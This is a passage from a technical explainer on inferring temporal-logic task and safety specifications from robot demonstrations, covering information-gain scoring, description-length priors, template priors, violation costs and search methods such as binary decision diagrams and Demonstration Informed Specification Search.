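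This test only partly solves the problem of the missing word "brown" in the gridworld, because it fails when the candidates are flexible enough to mimic the effect of the missing concern. The gridworld's wrong rule, "let some steps pass between water and charger", does this. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich set of objectives may explain any one demonstration fairly well, and that only many varied demonstrations would reveal that a concern is missing. A low β can also result from a clumsy demonstrator.

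The warning works only if all the objectives have the same scale. Doubling every weight in an objective and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so β values are not comparable across scales. The warning also fails if the observer sets the demonstrator's competence by hand, because each candidate then determines its own β regardless of the data. She should at least check that her best candidate fits the demonstrations better than the empty rule.

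### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a demonstrator's whole way of thinking, including its biases, cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, at least one planner connects the two, because a trivial planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. More data won't help, since they already assume the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every state.

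Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit the behaviour, favours absurd explanations over realistic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a planner and a reward, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Some absurd pairs, such as the trivial planner with a reward of zero everywhere, are barely longer than that description. A realistic account of a person has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

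The part about absurd pairs is a theorem for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that the realistic account must be longer is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

The argument also applies to specifications. A robot that always dries off before recharging could be a competent robot with a drying rule, or a perfectly incompetent one that is trying to recharge while wet. In the soft Bellman recursion, replacing φ with its complement and β with −β shifts every final value by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer cannot distinguish the two robots from any recording of their behaviour. The observer excludes the second robot only by requiring β to be positive, a choice made before seeing any data.

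Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of decision a normative assumption, and they don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this sort. The practical problem is to find the fewest assumptions that are enough to infer a demonstrator's goals.

The biases might still be learned from data, with some help. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposed learning them from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, it concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two kinds of help: starting from a planner that is close to noisily rational and letting it adapt, or training the planner on supervised examples. Hong and colleagues also cite simulations in which a learner that knew the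 type of bias did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfect one, presumably because some biases make people's choices vary more with what they want.

The easiest way for someone inferring a safety specification to get this help is to calibrate the model of the demonstrator first. Before recording the task with the unknown rule, she can have the same demonstrator do a few runs under a rule they both know, and fit β and any obvious biases to those runs. Behaviour alone cannot determine both the rule and the biases, but in these runs the rule is already known. She can then use the fitted values to infer the unknown rule, as long as the demonstrator is about as skilled at both tasks.

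## Scoring candidate specifications by information gain and description length

An observer with a model of the demonstrator can calculate how probable the demonstrations are under each candidate rule. For yes-or-no rules, the score that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published in 2018 reduces this calculation to a comparison between how often the demonstrations satisfy the rule and how often an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random would.

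This score favours strict rules, and the strictest rule that fits is a list of the recorded traces. It therefore needs a second term that penalises long rules.

### Deriving the information gain

The derivation uses the plain maximum entropy model, so it isn't meant for windy worlds. Let φ(ξ) be 1 if the trace ξ satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(ξ) be the product of the transition probabilities along the trace. Then

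Pr(ξ | M, φ) = w(ξ) · e^(β·φ(ξ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer sets β so that the modelled demonstrator satisfies the rule with some probability p.

Because φ(ξ) takes only two values, she can get rid of β. Write W₁ for the total weight of the traces that satisfy the rule and W₀ for the total weight of those that violate it:

Z = e^β · W₁ + W₀

p = e^β · W₁ / Z

1 − p = W₀ / Z

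It follows that a satisfying trace has probability w(ξ) · p/W₁ and a violating one has probability w(ξ) · (1 − p)/W₀. The random agent produces each trace with probability r(ξ) = w(ξ)/(W₁ + W₀), and satisfies the rule with probability q = W₁/(W₁ + W₀), the random satisfaction rate. Substituting these gives the closed form:

Pr(ξ | M, φ) = r(ξ) · p/q, if ξ satisfies φ

Pr(ξ | M, φ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q), if ξ violates φ

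For example, if p = 1 and q = 0.2, every acceptable trace is five times as likely as it is under random behaviour, and every unacceptable trace is impossible.

Now take n independent demonstrations, N of which satisfy the rule. Their log likelihood is

Σ ln r(ξ) + N · ln(p/q) + (n − N) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term is the same for every rule, so it drops out of any comparison. If the observer also estimates p as N/n, the rest becomes

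total gain = n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] = n · D(p ‖ q)

D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A total gain of g nats means that the recordings are e^g times as probable under the rule as under random behaviour.

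### The random agent as a baseline

The observer can estimate q by simulating the random agent many times, but this fails for very strict rules. If one random run in a million satisfies a rule, ten thousand simulated runs will almost certainly include none, and an estimate of zero makes the gain infinite. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used simulation for a rough estimate and then counted exactly, which took 0.4 seconds per rule on average. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) infer rules for packing boxes, such as "every orange touches another orange". They set a minimum of 0.01 for the estimated chance that a randomly placed object satisfies a rule.

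They also checked whether random placement was a reasonable substitute for arrangements made by a person with no rule in mind. The baseline was random placement for 20 of the 35 participants, and for the other 15 it was arrangements that people had made before seeing any pattern to follow. The two groups rated the resulting specifications about equally (p = 0.87 for a difference). A study this small could miss a moderate difference, but random placement wasn't obviously worse.

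The random agent is a worse baseline for a moving robot, because it mostly wanders around its starting point. Almost any robot with somewhere to go will satisfy "get five tiles away from the start" far more often than the random agent, even if nobody gave it that rule. Including the known task in every candidate helps, as in the 2018 experiment, where each candidate included "recharge and avoid lava". Suppose one random run in 100 completes that task, and one in 500 also obeys the drying rule. If every demonstration does both, the drying rule adds ln 5, or 1.6 nats, per demonstration. In effect, the baseline is now a random agent that happened to complete the known task.

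### Why a rule ties with its negation

If a demonstrator satisfies a rule at rate p and a random agent does so at rate q, they satisfy its negation at rates 1 − p and 1 − q. Substituting these rates into the formula only swaps its two terms, so a rule and its negation have the same information gain. For example, if all ten demonstrated runs avoid red tiles and half of random runs do, "never touch red" and "touch red at some point" both gain 6.9 nats. The score is therefore the same whether the robot is competently avoiding red tiles or trying to touch them and always failing.

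Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator is at least as good as random. Any rule with p < q gets probability zero, which removes "touch red at some point". This assumption has the same effect as requiring β to be positive.

It can also remove the true rule. The wind-blown agent's only run failed, so the true task would get probability zero unless the observer set p by hand.

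### Three rules and ten demonstrations

Suppose an observer has ten demonstrations and three candidate rules. All ten demonstrations satisfy rules A and B, but half of random runs also satisfy A, while a fifth satisfy B. Only eight demonstrations satisfy rule C, but just one random run in twenty does.

- Rule A gains 10 × ln(1/0.5) = 6.9 nats.
- Rule B gains 10 × ln(1/0.2) = 16.1 nats.
- Rule C gains 10 × [0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95)] = 19.1 nats.

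C scores best even though the demonstrator violated it twice, because doing something unusual eight times out of ten is less likely to happen by chance than doing something fairly common every time.

Whether C should rank first depends on how reliable the demonstrator is. The calculation uses a separate p for each rule, and C's is 0.8, which means the demonstrator succeeds 80% of the time. If the observer knows that this demonstrator keeps her rules 99% of the time, the observer should use p = 0.99 for every rule. B then gains 16.0 nats and C only 14.8, because such a reliable demonstrator is unlikely to fail twice.

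The failures could also be recording errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for faulty sensors and lost data by replacing each recorded trace with a group of traces that differ from it in a few places. They then look for the shortest formula that is consistent with at least one trace in every group. If a small correction to the recording would remove a violation, the observer doesn't have to assume that the demonstrator was careless. However, the search works only if some traces are labelled "unacceptable", because otherwise the shortest consistent formula is the one that accepts everything.

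### Charging for the length of a rule

A random agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of satisfying rule A ten times in a row. Ten passes are weaker evidence for the rule if the observer tried many others. Among a thousand unrelated rules that a random agent satisfies equally often, about one would pass all ten tests by luck.

Description length corrects for this. Specifying one of a thousand equally likely rules takes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which cancels A's gain almost exactly. More generally, the observer chooses a language for writing rules and gives each rule a prior probability proportional to e^(−length), with the length in nats. This is called an Occam prior, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor). The log posterior is then the gain minus the length, plus a constant.

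For illustration, we give A, B and C description lengths of 4, 7 and 12 nats, and add a fourth candidate, "exactly these ten traces". Each trace has 15 moves, with four possible actions at each move, and the world is deterministic, so there are 4¹⁵ possible traces, about a billion. We assume for now that the ten traces are all different.

| Rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random satisfaction rate | Total gain | Length | Net score |
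|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 4 | 2.9 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 7 | 9.1 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.05 | 19.1 | 12 | 7.1 |
| Exactly these ten traces | 10 of 10 | 10 in 4¹⁵ | 184.9 | 207.9 | −23.0 |

With the length term, B wins. Without it, the list would have won by more than 165 nats, even though a robot that followed the list could only replay the recordings. Each trace is 15 choices among four actions and takes 15 × ln 4 = 20.8 nats to write down, so listing ten traces takes 207.9 nats. A code that ignores the order of the list saves about 15 nats, but the net score is still −8. No code of this kind can bring the score above zero, because there are at least (T/n)ⁿ ways to choose n different traces from T. Specifying one choice therefore takes at least n · ln(T/n) nats, which is exactly the list's information gain.

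The description-length penalty doesn't prevent overfitting if the demonstrator repeats herself. If all ten recordings show the same route, the specification "exactly this trace" gains 207.9 nats and takes 20.8 to write, for a net score of 187. The formula assumes the recordings are independent, but people who know a good route take it again. Counting identical runs once reduces the net score to zero, though it is better to record on maps that require different routes.

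The original 2018 score had no length term. It gave equal prior probability to all candidates with p ≥ q, so among the rules that every demonstration satisfied, it always gave the highest score to the one with the lowest random rate. This worked in the experiment, where the top rule among the 930 candidates was exactly the drying rule. But the grammar that generated the candidates couldn't list the recordings tile by tile, so it had already excluded the long candidates.

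### The energy function and its weight

In their 2021 paper on specification search, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the length term explicit. They measure how badly a rule explains the recordings by its surprise, which is the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations, and combine this with the size of the rule in an energy function:

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ)

The posterior probability of a rule is proportional to e^(−U), so the rule with the lowest energy U is the most probable. With θ = 1 and both terms in nats, U is the length of a message that first states the rule and then describes the demonstrations in a code suited to that rule. In the example above, describing the ten traces with no rule takes 207.9 nats. With rule B, stating the rule takes 7 nats and describing the traces takes 191.8, for a total of 198.8. The difference of 9.1 nats is B's net score.

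The weight θ sets how much the recordings count relative to simplicity. In this example, the rule that accepts everything scores best when θ is below 0.43, B scores best between 0.43 and 1.19, and the list of ten traces scores best above 1.19. A moderate increase in θ can therefore lead the observer to memorise the recordings instead of inferring a rule from them. If the list isn't a candidate, B stays ahead until θ reaches 1.68, when C overtakes it. Counting every recording twice has the same effect as doubling θ, so an observer who suspects that her recordings are less independent than they look should lower θ.

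The 2021 experiments set θ to 1, but the paper defines size in bits and surprise with a natural logarithm. Converting both to nats gives an effective weight of 0.69, so the prior was somewhat stronger than a weight of 1 suggests.

Size also breaks ties between rules that the demonstrations can't distinguish. The automata with the lowest energy captured the drying rule after one or two demonstrations, but they accepted different behaviour from the true automaton in situations the agent had no chance to demonstrate. Some of these variants had exactly the same energy.

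### Six runs under the causal model

For windy worlds, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia computed likelihoods with maximum causal entropy instead. They tested this on six demonstrations in an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32 at each step. The task was to recharge within ten steps while avoiding lava and obeying the drying rule. Five demonstrations satisfied it. In the sixth, which was not labelled as a failure, the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time.

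The scores, with the rationality coefficient fitted separately for each candidate, are log likelihoods relative to the rule that accepts everything:

| Candidate | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
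| All three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 nats higher than the version without lava avoidance, a factor of about 160,000. It would still score higher after a length penalty, such as the 6.8 nats needed to pick the lava clause out of a class of 930 candidates.

Scores can be negative here because the model compares every action with its alternatives, whereas information gain is based on a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The score of −22 probably arises because an agent whose only aim is to avoid lava has no reason to go near it, since one slip could be fatal. The demonstrators were trying to reach a destination, so their routes make little sense for such an agent.

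A specification's score is also not the sum of its clauses' scores. Adding lava avoidance to "recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge and don't recharge while wet" raises it by 12. An observer who tested each clause separately and discarded those with negative scores would have lost two of the three true clauses, including lava avoidance. Cuellar and colleagues do test clauses separately, and keep a clause if the probability that random placements would satisfy it in every demonstration is below 0.05. Separate testing is safer when the objects stand still and the clauses concern their final arrangement than when a robot has to trade off aims along the way.

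All eight candidates in the table are built from parts of the true task, so the test didn't include any plausible but wrong rule, such as "visit brown before every recharge". It also used equal priors. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from only one or two demonstrations, but leave the choice of prior open.

### Priors built from templates

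Instead of charging for length, one can put a prior on the parts of a formula. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, do this with a fixed template:

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

The global part contains conditions that must always hold, the eventual part contains subtasks the agent must complete, and the order part states which subtasks must come before which. In the first two parts, the prior includes each possible clause independently with probability 0.8. Three priors are compared for the order: one fixed sequence of all the subtasks, several separate chains, and a branching structure in which each subtask comes before everything below it on its branch.

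An inclusion probability of 0.8 favours longer specifications, contrary to Occam's razor. Before any data, a clause is four times as likely to be in the specification as out of it, so adding one raises the score by 1.4 nats. The prior therefore treats each possible condition as part of the specification until the demonstrations violate it.

Their preferred likelihood is inspired by the size principle from psychology, under which examples that fit a narrow concept favour it over a broad one. A formula with k clauses has 2ᵏ combinations of true and false clauses, which they treat as equally likely by chance. Each satisfying demonstration therefore multiplies the formula's odds by 2ᵏ, doubling them once per clause. This is the information gain with every clause's random satisfaction rate fixed at 0.5, so ten satisfying demonstrations add 6.9 nats per clause, as they did for rule A. They set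 the penalty for violations so that one failure cancels four successes, which means rule C's eight successes and two failures would cancel exactly.

When an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding randomly placed threats, this likelihood recovered the complete specification better than a flat one that scores every satisfied formula equally. The flat likelihood tended to favour simple formulas that all the demonstrations satisfied but that captured little of the task.

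With the random rate fixed at 0.5, the method needs no model of the world, but it gives a clause that nearly every agent would satisfy anyway as much credit as one that almost none would. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, report results that seem to show this problem. They applied an extended version, which also learns from runs labelled as failures, to 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had graded. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the inferred rule added requirements that the strike aircraft release their weapons and that the friendly side shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. The researchers attribute these extra clauses to how often the events accompanied success.

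The inferred rules still predicted the expert's grades better than recurrent neural networks. The rules scored between 0.67 and 0.88 across the three objectives on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while the networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53. This comparison is weak because the networks predicted only the most common outcome, even on their training data.

Runs labelled as failures are valuable because they can eliminate rules that are too loose. If a rule accepts a run labelled as a failure, either the rule or the label is wrong. Successful runs never contradict a loose rule, but only make it less probable than a stricter rule that they also satisfy.

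A test with real people setting a dinner table shows how an order prior can mislead. The true rule required the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule also required the fork before the spoon, an order people had followed in all but four runs. Since each failure cancels four successes, the four failures cancel 16 of the 67 successes and leave 51 in favour of the clause. Information gain would also have favoured the clause, by about 34 nats if the fork would come first half the time by chance. The fork order was a real habit, but a score that measures regularity doesn't distinguish habits from requirements. With the prior made of separate chains, which favours rules with less ordering, the true rule stayed among the top five candidates at every sample size.

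### Counting the steps that break a rule

Yes-or-no scores ignore how badly a trace breaks a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure the size of a violation instead. The violation cost of a trace is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the rule:

Viol(ξ) = min over N of Σ γᵗ for t in N, such that ξ without the steps in N satisfies φ

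Here N is the set of deleted steps. With γ = 0.9, a robot that touches lava at steps 3 and 4 has a cost of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 1.39. A robot that steps on blue at step 3 and recharges at step 7 without drying off needs only one deletion, and later deletions add less, so its cost is 0.9⁷ = 0.48.

One method scores a rule by subtracting a random agent's violation cost from the demonstrator's, and lower scores are better. The comparison with a random agent again prevents a trivial rule from getting the best score. A rule that accepts everything is never violated, so it scores zero, while a rule with a lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for the random agent scores below zero.

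One can compute the demonstrator's cost from the states she reached or from the actions she chose. In a two-state test world, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. As with the wind-blown agent, scoring by outcomes alone was misleading. The true rule, "always be in the good state", tied with a rule that nothing can satisfy, and the impossible rule ranked first in most of the 20 runs. When the score used the actions instead, the true rule was among the best candidates in all 20.

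In a second world, a vacuum-cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search never returned that rule, but it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again" in every run. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better, because they are simpler and produce the same trajectories. That defence is fair for that room, but in a different room a robot with the simpler rules could clean by some other means. The world was deterministic, so the three demonstrations were identical and gave no more information than one.

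Violation cost is a more sensitive measure than a yes-or-no count, but its unit is discounted time steps, which have no natural conversion to formula length. Kasenberg and Scheutz measure length as the number of symbols, report every formula that no other beats on both violation cost and length, and leave the choice to the designer. If fit is measured by likelihood instead, fit and description length are both in nats, so probability theory determines their relative weight.

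### How the choice of language sets the prior

A rule's description length depends on the language in which the observer writes it. Suppose her language has seven logical operators and the four colours, and each symbol adds ln 11 = 2.4 nats. The drying rule, H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)), has ten symbols and a length of 24 nats. The wrong rule "visit brown before every recharge", H(yellow ⇒ P brown), has five symbols and a length of 12 nats. The wrong rule's prior probability is therefore more than 100,000 times that of the right one.

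If the vocabulary also includes the word "wet", meaning that the robot has touched water and not dried off since, the drying rule becomes H ¬(wet ∧ yellow). It then has five symbols, the same length as the other rule, even though the robot and the recordings are unchanged.

The choice of specification language stops mattering with enough data, because translating a rule from one expressive language to another adds a fixed number of nats to its description length, while the information gain grows with every demonstration. But with five or ten demonstrations, a difference of 12 nats can easily decide the result. Data preparation can affect the result in the same way. In their 2021 experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues deleted the plain white tiles from the traces they used as labelled examples and merged repeated colours into one, which steered the search away from automata that count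 steps.

The effect isn't always large. Cuellar and colleagues repeated their inference with a looser template that allowed more kinds of clause, and got identical specifications. Eight demonstrations, each with several objects, apparently provided enough evidence to outweigh the template. An observer can run the same check by rewriting her candidates in a second reasonable language and seeing whether the best-scoring one changes.

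### Rules that are too strict or too loose

A length term makes the observer's conclusions looser when data are scarce. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) illustrates this with the task "reach a, and after that reach b". From ten samples, its method inferred only that the system reaches b with probability above 0.97. With more samples, it added that the system reaches a with probability above 0.94, but neither formula states the order.

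The clauses that need the most demonstrations before the score favours them may be the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose a clause adds 12 nats to the description length and every demonstration satisfies it. If half of random runs would also satisfy it, the score favours including it after 18 demonstrations. If 90% would, it takes 114, and if 99% would, nearly 1,200. The score therefore gives almost no value to a ban on something a random agent rarely encounters, however bad the consequences of breaking it. Rare hazards are hard to infer from a handful of recordings, so the observer should write down the ones she already knows about.

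A specification that is too strict is often less harmful than one that is too loose, but it can still be unsafe. Shah and colleagues note in their supervised study that extra ordering constraints restrict the robot unnecessarily but don't make it do anything wrong. That is true when the robot is placing forks and spoons. But a robot required to visit a brown tile before every recharge will run out of power on a map with no brown tiles, which is a safety failure if it is carrying medicine. A monitor with too strict a rule also raises false alarms, and people learn to ignore it.

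The most probable rule is therefore not always the one to give the robot. If the net scores in the worked example are right, B has a probability of 88% and C 12%. Suppose breaking C when it is the real rule would do 100 units of harm, while obeying it needlessly would do 1 unit of harm by causing detours. The expected harm is about 12 units from ignoring C and about 0.9 from obeying it, so the robot should obey C along with B, provided it can satisfy both. But if writing C took two more symbols in the chosen language, at 2.4 nats each, C's probability would fall to about 0.1%, and by the same calculation the robot should ignore it.

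## Searching large sets of temporal rules

Scoring can only rank rules that someone has proposed, and real candidate classes are far larger than the three or eight rules in the worked examples so far. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the number of rules of a given length in a temporal logic without "until". The number grows almost sevenfold with each added symbol. There are about nine million rules with ten symbols, the length of the drying rule, and scoring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take six weeks. Finite automata can have any number of states, so there are infinitely many of them.

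A program can learn a reward by starting from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction makes the demonstrations more probable. It can't search for rules this way because rules have no gradient. Changing "always" to "eventually" can turn a rule that no demonstration satisfies into one that they all satisfy, with no intermediate rules to indicate whether the change is an improvement.

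Each score also takes a lot of computation. Checking whether a recorded trace satisfies a rule is fast, but computing an exact random satisfaction rate requires counting all the traces that satisfy the rule. That problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

### Scoring only the strictest rules

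Suppose two rules accept the same demonstrations, and every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The random agent can't satisfy the first rule more often than the second, so the first has at least as high an information gain. The observer can therefore skip the second rule without computing its random rate.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues based their 2018 search on this fact. (The inequality printed in their Lemma 2 runs the wrong way. The proof has it right: for a fixed set of accepted demonstrations, the score never rises as the random rate rises.) For example, take ten demonstrations, in four of which the robot went through water and then dried off, and four rules ordered from strictest to loosest:

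| Rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random satisfaction rate | Total gain | Must the observer compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch red, blue or brown | 6 | 0.05 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Never touch red or blue | 6 | 0.1 | 7.5 | No |
| Never touch red | 10 | 0.3 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Accept everything | 10 | 1 | 0 | No |

In a sequence like this, the number of demonstrations that satisfy each rule never falls from one rule to the next, so a binary search quickly finds the first rule in each group with the same count. Ten demonstrations give at most eleven groups, so even a sequence of a thousand rules needs no more than eleven random rates.

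Most candidate classes can't be ordered in a single sequence from strictest to loosest, because they contain many pairs of rules, such as "never touch red" and "visit yellow", where neither rule implies the other. For these classes, the search uses a diagram that links stricter rules to looser ones. It starts at the rule that nothing satisfies and moves towards looser rules, counting how many demonstrations each one accepts. If a rule accepts no more demonstrations than one of its stricter neighbours does, the search skips it. Otherwise, it computes the rule's random rate.

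Each of the 930 candidate rules began with "historically" or "once", followed by a statement or an implication between two statements. A statement could mention up to two colours, negated or not, joined by "and" or "since". A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, worked out which rules implied which. This step can be slow, but the resulting diagram can be reused for any map with the same colours.

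With five demonstrations, the search found the drying rule in about 95 seconds, after computing 172 random rates (18% of the total). Scoring all 930 candidates would have taken about six minutes. That isn't a large saving, especially as the 95 seconds don't include building the diagram.

The shortcut works only if the score is information gain alone. With a penalty for length, a shorter, looser rule can outscore a stricter one that accepts the same demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia warn that a prior can overpower any structure in the likelihood that a search could use. The observer can still use the strictest rule's gain as an upper limit for the looser rules in its group. If that gain minus the smallest possible length penalty is below the best net score so far, the observer can skip the group.

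### Merging histories with the same future

The lattice search reduces the number of random rates to compute, but each one still involves a vast number of traces. A binary decision diagram makes counting them manageable by merging histories whose remaining differences don't affect the result.

Suppose a robot makes three moves and then drives onto a charger. With each move it can enter a blue, brown, plain or red tile. It must never touch red, and it must be dry when it reaches the charger. There are 64 possible sequences of moves, and a tree that shows them all has 21 points at which the robot makes a choice. Two operations shrink the tree:

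- **Merge points that have identical futures.** "Blue, then brown" and "brown, then plain" both leave a dry robot with one move to go, so they can share a node.
- **Delete choices that make no difference.** Once the robot has touched red, no later move can save the run, so that branch can go straight to "reject".

Five nodes remain:

| Node | Blue | Brown | Plain | Red | Acceptable ways to finish |
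|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1, dry | Move 2, wet | Move 2, dry | Move 2, dry | Reject | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |
| Move 2, dry | Move 3, wet | Move 3, dry | Move 3, dry | Reject | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Move 2, wet | Move 3, wet | Move 3, dry | Move 3, wet | Reject | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Move 3, dry | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | 2 |
| Move 3, wet | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | 1 |

The last column, filled in from the bottom up, gives the random satisfaction rate, which is 22% because 14 of the 64 sequences are acceptable. Each additional move adds only two nodes to the diagram. With ten moves, the tree would have 349,525 choice points and the diagram would have 19.

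A binary diagram works the same way but splits every choice into yes-or-no questions. Four actions need two such questions, and a gust of wind with a probability of 1/32 needs five coin flips. The diagram also supports the soft Bellman recursion, but the recursion's values grow with the number of options, so the program has to add ln 4 for every deleted choice among four actions. If a robot touches red on its first move, its two remaining moves are pointless and add 2 ln 4, or about 2.8.

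Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove a limit on the size of the diagram:

number of nodes ≤ τ · (log₂|A| + q) · 2^q · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|

Here τ is the number of steps, q is the number of coin flips per step, and |A|, |S| and |S_φ| are the numbers of actions, world states and states of the automaton that monitors the rule. The limit grows linearly with episode length, whereas the tree grows exponentially. The limit grows much faster with q, so very precise probabilities require a lot of computing resources.

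In practice the diagrams are much smaller than this limit, which is 573,440 nodes for each state of the monitor in the ten-step gridworld. The diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. Adding a requirement can shrink a diagram. The diagram for "avoid lava" had 1,797 nodes and the one for "recharge" had 1,628, but the diagram for both together had only 523, presumably because more histories end in certain failure.

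Building diagrams for 930 candidates would take 25 minutes at 1.6 seconds each. An infinite class needs a way to choose which candidates to build diagrams for, which this paper left as an open problem.

### Using surprise to propose the next automaton

Demonstration Informed Specification Search, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published in 2021, uses the current candidate's failures to choose the next one. It takes advantage of existing programs that find small automata consistent with traces labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Demonstrations don't come with labels for the paths not taken, so the method guesses them:

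1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with all the labels so far. At the start there are none.
2. Work out how an agent trying to satisfy this automaton would act, and find the points where the demonstrator did something surprising.
3. Take a path that leaves the demonstration at one of those points, and give it the opposite label from the one the automaton gives it.
4. Add this labelled path to the list and return to step 1.

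The robot in the example goes out of its way to dry off before recharging. This detour is surprising if the current automaton requires only "recharge and avoid lava", so the method labels the shorter route unacceptable. The true task, which includes the drying rule, is among the simplest automata that reject the shorter route and accept the detour.

The method has to decide which path to relabel. The surprise of the demonstrations has no gradient with respect to the automaton, but it does have one with respect to the value of leaving the demonstrated path at each point k:

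∂(surprise)/∂Vₖ = Σ over demonstrated actions i → j of nᵢⱼ · (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of demonstrations that contain the action leading from point i to point j. The probability that an agent at i follows the demonstrations as far as k and leaves them there is pᵢₖ, and pⱼₖ is the same probability for an agent at j.

For example, suppose there are only two routes, the automaton accepts both, and the robot takes the longer one. The model gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the demonstration has a surprise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The gradient at the junction is +0.5, so lowering the shorter route's value would reduce the surprise. If the next automaton rejects the shorter route, that route's value drops from β to 0. With β = 10, as in the experiments, the probability of the longer route rises above 0.9999 and the surprise falls almost to zero.

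A negative gradient calls for the opposite change. The demonstrator may have taken an action that looks risky because the automaton rejects many of the paths that could follow it. Labelling one of those paths acceptable makes the action look safer. (The method should usually choose points where the gradient is large, but the exponent in the published pseudocode has a minus sign that would favour small ones. Anyone implementing the method should check this.)

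Some of the guessed labels will be wrong, so the method needs a way to abandon them. It uses simulated annealing, in which the search sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often over time. Every ten iterations, it also restores one of the best candidates so far and the labels that produced it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments on an eight-by-eight grid where the robot had a 1/32 chance of being blown off course at each step. In the incremental experiment, they gave the method two parts of the task, recharging and avoiding lava, along with one unfinished run in which the robot slipped into water and went to dry off. In the monolithic experiment, the method had to learn the whole task from a completed version of that run and a second run in which the robot went directly to a charger. The candidates were all finite automata that read the four tile colours.

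They compared the method with two simpler searches. One went through automata in order of size and could skip any that rejected the demonstrations. The other relabelled paths as the full method did, but chose at random the point where each path left the demonstration.

The full method found better automata in fewer iterations than either of them. In the incremental experiment, it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton. In the monolithic experiment, the largest improvement came at iteration 15, when it inferred that touching lava means permanent failure.

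The savings in computing time were less consistent. The incremental runs took 353 seconds with the full method, 464 with random choices and 820 with enumeration. The monolithic runs took 542, 764 and 617 seconds, in the same order. Planning for each new automaton took most of this time, and the full method revisited old ones more often, so the number of iterations is a fairer measure of how well it chooses candidates.

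In both experiments, the best automata captured the drying rule. They differed from the true automaton mainly in what they accepted after the robot reached a tile on the left of the map. That tile was effectively a dead end within the 15-step horizon, so automata with different rules for what should happen next predicted the same behaviour, and a longer search would not have separated them.

The method can also go wrong when two actions have the same effect, such as pushing against either wall in a corner. If another action would have the same effect as the last action of a good demonstration, the method may treat it as an alternative and label the resulting path unacceptable, which in effect rejects the demonstration. To avoid this, the method can treat all actions as equivalent at first and separate two of them only when some candidate assigns them different values.

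### Continuous movements and imperfect demonstrators

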